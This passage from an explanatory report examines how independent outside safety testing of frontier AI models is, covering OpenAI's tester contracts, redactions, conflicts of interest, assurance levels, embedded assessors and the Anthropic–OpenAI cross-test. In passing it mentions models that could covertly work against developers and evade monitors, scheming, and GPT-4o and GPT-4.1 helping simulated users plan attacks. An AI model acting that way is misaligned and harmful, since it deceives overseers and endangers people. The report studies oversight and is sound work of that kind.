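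Scope can also change during the work. Transluce may ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Any tester could do the same with little effort, and readers would learn much more from it than from a general statement that access was "sufficient".

### What testers sign

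In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. One agreement lets a tester use its work for noncommercial research and academic publication, provided it reveals no confidential information without OpenAI's permission. The tester must also get OpenAI's written approval of the work before publishing it. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpt doesn't limit the reasons OpenAI can refuse approval.

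The definition of confidential information covers anything a tester creates or discovers by using a "non-public" model, meaning any model, version or snapshot that the public can't use on the proposed publication date. Results about the released version become easier to publish once the model is out. But developers don't normally release the helpful-only version, so results from it would stay confidential indefinitely unless OpenAI agreed to publication.

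The terms of the agreement are also confidential, so a tester who signs it needs permission to disclose any terms that OpenAI has not made public.

Another, less restrictive excerpt lets researchers publish noncommercial work on generally available models without OpenAI's approval, and most of its confidentiality duties end after two years, except for trade secrets. The two excerpts also use different names for the parties, which suggests that OpenAI has more than one standard contract. Readers therefore can't assume that one tester's terms apply to another.

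Developers have good reasons for some of these restrictions. OpenAI uses confidentiality agreements so that it can share unreleased models and internal results. Companies also fear that evaluators working on their premises could take secrets to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Testers also make mistakes, and the developer may be the only one able to spot them.

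These reasons support advance review and narrow redactions. They support a general right of refusal much less strongly, because a company can usually protect a trade secret by removing a paragraph.

Redactions vary in how much they hide. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents in July and August 2026, they gave the company a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. CNA reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary and that the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. So readers can't tell how much is missing or whether it would change the conclusions. METR and Redwood expect more transparency in future work.

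### Money and other ties

OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline the offer. Payment never depends on the results. This rules out the most obvious conflict of interest, a bonus for a clean report, but an assessor that wants another contract next year still has a reason to avoid a dispute with OpenAI.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes several other conflicts of interest. An assessor may rely on a company for regular work, still hold shares from a past job there, or hope to work there later. The paper cites research which found that similar incentives biased financial auditors' findings in management's favour. Its best-known example is Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked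 signs of fraud.

An assessor can have a conflict of interest without taking a fee. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR acknowledges that working with unreleased models and receiving free computing give it an incentive to keep relations with AI companies "cordial". METR also shares a research centre with some employees of AI labs, and some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with company staff. METR says it otherwise takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, controls its own research methods, and now has a conflict of interest policy.

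It would be unfair to trust METR less than a tester that has disclosed nothing. Personal ties are common in this field, which Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, estimates has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably met during their careers. Such ties are most worrying when a result depends on judgement. A tester who is friends with the developer's staff might be too generous when deciding whether a model's lie was serious, but could hardly alter a count of completed tasks.

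Accenture has a more direct commercial conflict. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture, a consulting firm, would provide the field's first embedded evaluators, people who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. But Accenture's business with Anthropic also includes promoting Anthropic's AI tools to large organisations. If the evaluators found a serious safety problem, Accenture might find those tools harder to sell.

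According to NPR, the two companies' press releases did not address this. Accenture may well keep the two teams apart, but readers need to know whether the evaluators' pay or promotion depends on anyone responsible for the commercial work, and how much that work is worth. A consulting firm with many clients could probably afford to lose Anthropic more easily than a small nonprofit could, so the conflict might be mild, but nobody can judge that from the announcement.

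Joint research creates a subtler tie between tester and developer. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has worked with OpenAI to stress-test training meant to prevent scheming, and it will now assess whether OpenAI's training gives models an incentive to subvert oversight. The earlier work makes Apollo better qualified, but Apollo could end up judging methods it helped to study, so a second opinion from someone without that history would be valuable.

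### Who acts on the results

A tester can recommend a delay, but the developer decides whether to release the model. The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety processes and governance but don't replace them.

Readers can still check whether the developer responded. After the outside review of its gpt-oss experiment, OpenAI listed the recommendations it had adopted and explained why it rejected the others. Critics can dispute those explanations, but they can't do that if a company says only that it "took feedback into account".

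Who reads the report inside the company also matters. Under its agreement, Transluce will send its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes about access or redactions to that committee. Executives who want to launch a product therefore won't be the only people who know what Transluce found.

### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, produced AEF-1, which sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside assessments. AEF-1 includes questions about testing conditions and conflicts of interest. NPR reports that several evaluators have adopted it voluntarily. SecureBio helped develop it and applies it to every model assessment it does. Transluce, whose head of governance chairs the Forum, will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

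The table shows how SecureBio puts the standard into practice.

| Area | What SecureBio does | What it discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Asks for a near-final version and one without safeguards | Versions, dates and any shortage that affected the result |
| Conflicts | Refuses payment that depends on results, and control by a developer | Funding or its absence, and other ties |
| Control | Chooses the methods and writes its own analysis | Tests, tools and settings |
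| Redaction | Removes dangerous details and protected intellectual property | Whether the redactions materially affect the conclusions |

A developer may identify confidential business information in SecureBio's report but may not remove a result because it is unfavourable. This limits the developer more clearly than the general approval clause in OpenAI's published excerpt does. If a contract contained that clause without any limit, the tester could promise readers an independent report only if OpenAI approved it.

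SecureBio takes its own precautions to protect results from a developer's influence, even after the contract is in place. It keeps part of each evaluation private and compares a model's scores on the private and shared parts, which can reveal whether the developer has prepared the model for the test. It also forbids companies from training on any of its tasks.

Readers learned about the lost day of testing from SecureBio's AEF-1 disclosure on GPT-6 Astra, but adopting the standard had not prevented the loss. AEF-1 gives testers a common way to report poor conditions, but the developer still controls most of those conditions. Testers also write their own disclosures, so readers have to trust that the disclosures are honest and complete.

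### Four levels of assurance

Even a fully independent tester can be misled if it relies on information the developer supplies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | What the audit can support | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The best current practice; recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
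| AAL-2 | A broader view of risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Conclusions that take still less on trust and cover the relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

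Suppose a company claims that a monitor checks everything its agents do. At AAL-1, an auditor might test the monitor on examples the company provides. At AAL-2, the auditor might also look at internal records and interview staff to see where the monitor runs. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to show that the company had not hidden an unmonitored set of agents. Nobody can do this yet, because companies run models on huge numbers of machines.

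Honest auditors are not enough for the higher levels, because the tools for checking a company's claims don't exist. Brundage and colleagues want developers, governments and charitable funders to pay for research on those tools. They also want audit conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change, since a model or its surrounding software may change within days.

Many of the paper's authors work for organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, that assess AI companies. They would gain from more auditing, so their recommendations should be examined carefully. Their admission that the top two levels are out of reach goes against this interest, because it limits what their organisations can claim to offer.

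### Embedded assessors

A short test of a nearly finished model can't show what happened during its development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model. A tester who receives only a finished model can't examine those procedures.

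OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November, the company named its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its agreements with them differ greatly.

| Assessor | Main task | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI pre-approves the employees Apollo can freely talk to |
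| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No publication of results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

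Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce will work for six weeks, starting in early December. It accepts no payment, though OpenAI pays for its computing, equipment and workspace. METR may set its own priorities within the chosen training run. METR and OpenAI have also tentatively agreed on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring but haven't settled its scope.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that Goodfire's role is closest to ordinary contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal may be a sign of independence, but an assessor should disclose ties such as takeover talks.

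The rules on interviews may matter most for Apollo. It can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee told Apollo that somebody had switched off a monitor for a weekend, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, such as the monitor's records, to publish this. If OpenAI refused to confirm the claim, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

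The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also gives the company under assessment a say in which testimony becomes public. Apollo's right to report refusals makes that power less dangerous, though readers learn little if they are told only that OpenAI declined to confirm "a statement about monitoring".

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect the conclusions. These terms are considerably better for readers than those of METR and Redwood's review a few months earlier.

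### Is this what OpenAI promised?

Critics say the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Losing access to employees is serious because they can point out questions that outsiders have failed to ask.

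Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that OpenAI would not have the final say over so much in a truly independent investigation. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also consider the agreements a retreat. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason for the firings was that the researchers had inappropriately shared information during an outside safety collaboration. He argues that even if the firings were justified, they could make other employees afraid to talk to assessors.

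OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, says the assessors are getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use.

The critics are right about the promise. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it has no reason to understate what it negotiated. But the assessors will see more than outside testers usually do, including training checkpoints, internal test results and, for Apollo, behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have flagged. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027.

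The most important gap may be that, as thezvi notes, none of the four assessors is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. AAL-2, one of the four assurance levels, calls for deeper access and a broader view of the company. The agreements offer some of that access but not the broader view.

Testers with more access also need more time to use it. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Six weeks is much longer, but a large number of transcripts could still overwhelm a small team.

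### Paying testers without the developer choosing them

Government institutes don't need fees from the companies they test, and they can publish awkward results about themselves and others. AISI, for example, published a higher rate for Astra's supply-chain attacks than OpenAI did, and it disclosed its own accident.

Even so, these institutes depend on developers for access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with both institutes as voluntary. The institutes also answer to governments, which may want the domestic AI industry to succeed or may use the models themselves. Brundage and colleagues ask for auditors who are free from political as well as commercial influence. A commissioner could reduce the risk of political influence by using institutes from two countries, since they are less likely to face the same pressure.

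Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, to select and pay assessors. Assessors would move to a different developer after a set period. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million a year on spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. Large American companies pay similar amounts for financial audits.

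A fund would remove the two most obvious conflicts of interest. The developer would no longer choose its assessor, and an assessor could publish a harsh report without risking its next fee from that company. But a fund with no legal power couldn't make a developer hand over a model or accept a longer test, and the companies could stop contributing. Koivula and Tlaie therefore want further protections, including a channel through which assessors can report interference and sanctions on companies that retaliate. These protections would probably need the backing of a law or a binding contract.

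### What is voluntary and what is law

On 29 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House that includes a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing their safety practices. The accord may already have had some effect, since OpenAI presents its November agreements as support for its commitments under it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But a company could choose a friendly auditor and a narrow scope and still claim to have kept the pledge.

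In the European Union, a developer's duty to use independent evaluators depends on whether it has signed the Code of Practice. NPR describes outside evaluation under the AI Act as recommended but not required, while Koivula and Tlaie say the Code sets out when independent assessments are required. Both descriptions make sense, because only companies that sign the Code take on its commitments. The Code's rule on independent evaluators doesn't apply if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if an early search has failed to find anyone suitable. A developer that hasn't signed must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

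The second exception could become important. Few organisations can test frontier models well, so a developer might try in good faith and still not find one in time. But it might also fail because it offered too little time or demanded terms that good evaluators refused. A developer relying on this exception should publish whom it approached, when, and on what terms.

NPR reported at the end of September that no law required third-party evaluations, but developers should check that against the current texts of Illinois's SB 315 and California's 2026 acts, including when each duty begins, who counts as independent, and whether the law requires an outside test or only disclosure. California's SB 53, from 2025, requires large developers to report how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but doesn't require them to use any.

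Lawsuits are another source of information, because a court can order a company to produce documents that it would never have shown an assessor. They come too late to replace a pre-release test. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. OpenAI can contest that claim.

### The questions applied to a test between rivals

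In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and both published their findings on 27 August. The exercise is a good case for applying the six questions because the testers had plenty of expertise and an obvious conflict of interest. The answers below concern Anthropic's assessment of OpenAI's models, as Bowman and colleagues describe it.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
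| Who chose the tester? | The two companies chose each other |
| Who set the scope? | Anthropic picked its own tests and four public OpenAI models |
| Who paid? | The companies swapped tests, so each got a rival's view of its own models |
| Who could block publication? | The companies exchanged results beforehand to prevent misunderstandings; Bowman and colleagues describe no right of approval |
| What other ties exist? | They compete for the same customers |
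| Who decides what follows? | Each developer, for models already on sale |

Anthropic had more freedom over its methods than most paid testers, but less access than some. It couldn't use tests that required access to the models' private reasoning, and it left out o3-pro because its tools didn't work well with that model. OpenAI did relax some of the filters around its models, so the results describe the models themselves rather than what a ChatGPT user would have experienced.

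Competition could push the findings in either direction. Anthropic might gain by making OpenAI's models look dangerous, but it also knew that OpenAI was about to publish a report on Claude, which could encourage both companies to be gentle. Adding a third company, so that no two companies tested each other, would weaken the incentive to be gentle.

Anthropic also had an advantage because it ran the same tests on its own Claude models, which its researchers knew much better, and used a Claude model to conduct and grade the conversations. The grader normally didn't see which model it was judging. But the conversations started from 250 prompts that Bowman and colleagues call fairly arbitrary, and they warn that the absolute scores have no meaning. For these reasons, they did not prioritize precise comparisons between the companies' models.

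Some of the findings deserve more trust than others. Anthropic concluded that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were overall at least as well aligned as its own models. A company has little commercial reason to exaggerate a rival's good behaviour, so bias probably doesn't explain this result.

Anthropic also found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests, including planning attacks. That finding suited Anthropic, so it needs more support. Anthropic published transcript excerpts and both models were publicly available, so a sceptical researcher could try similar requests without either company's permission, although OpenAI's ordinary filters might have blocked some of the replies that Anthropic saw.
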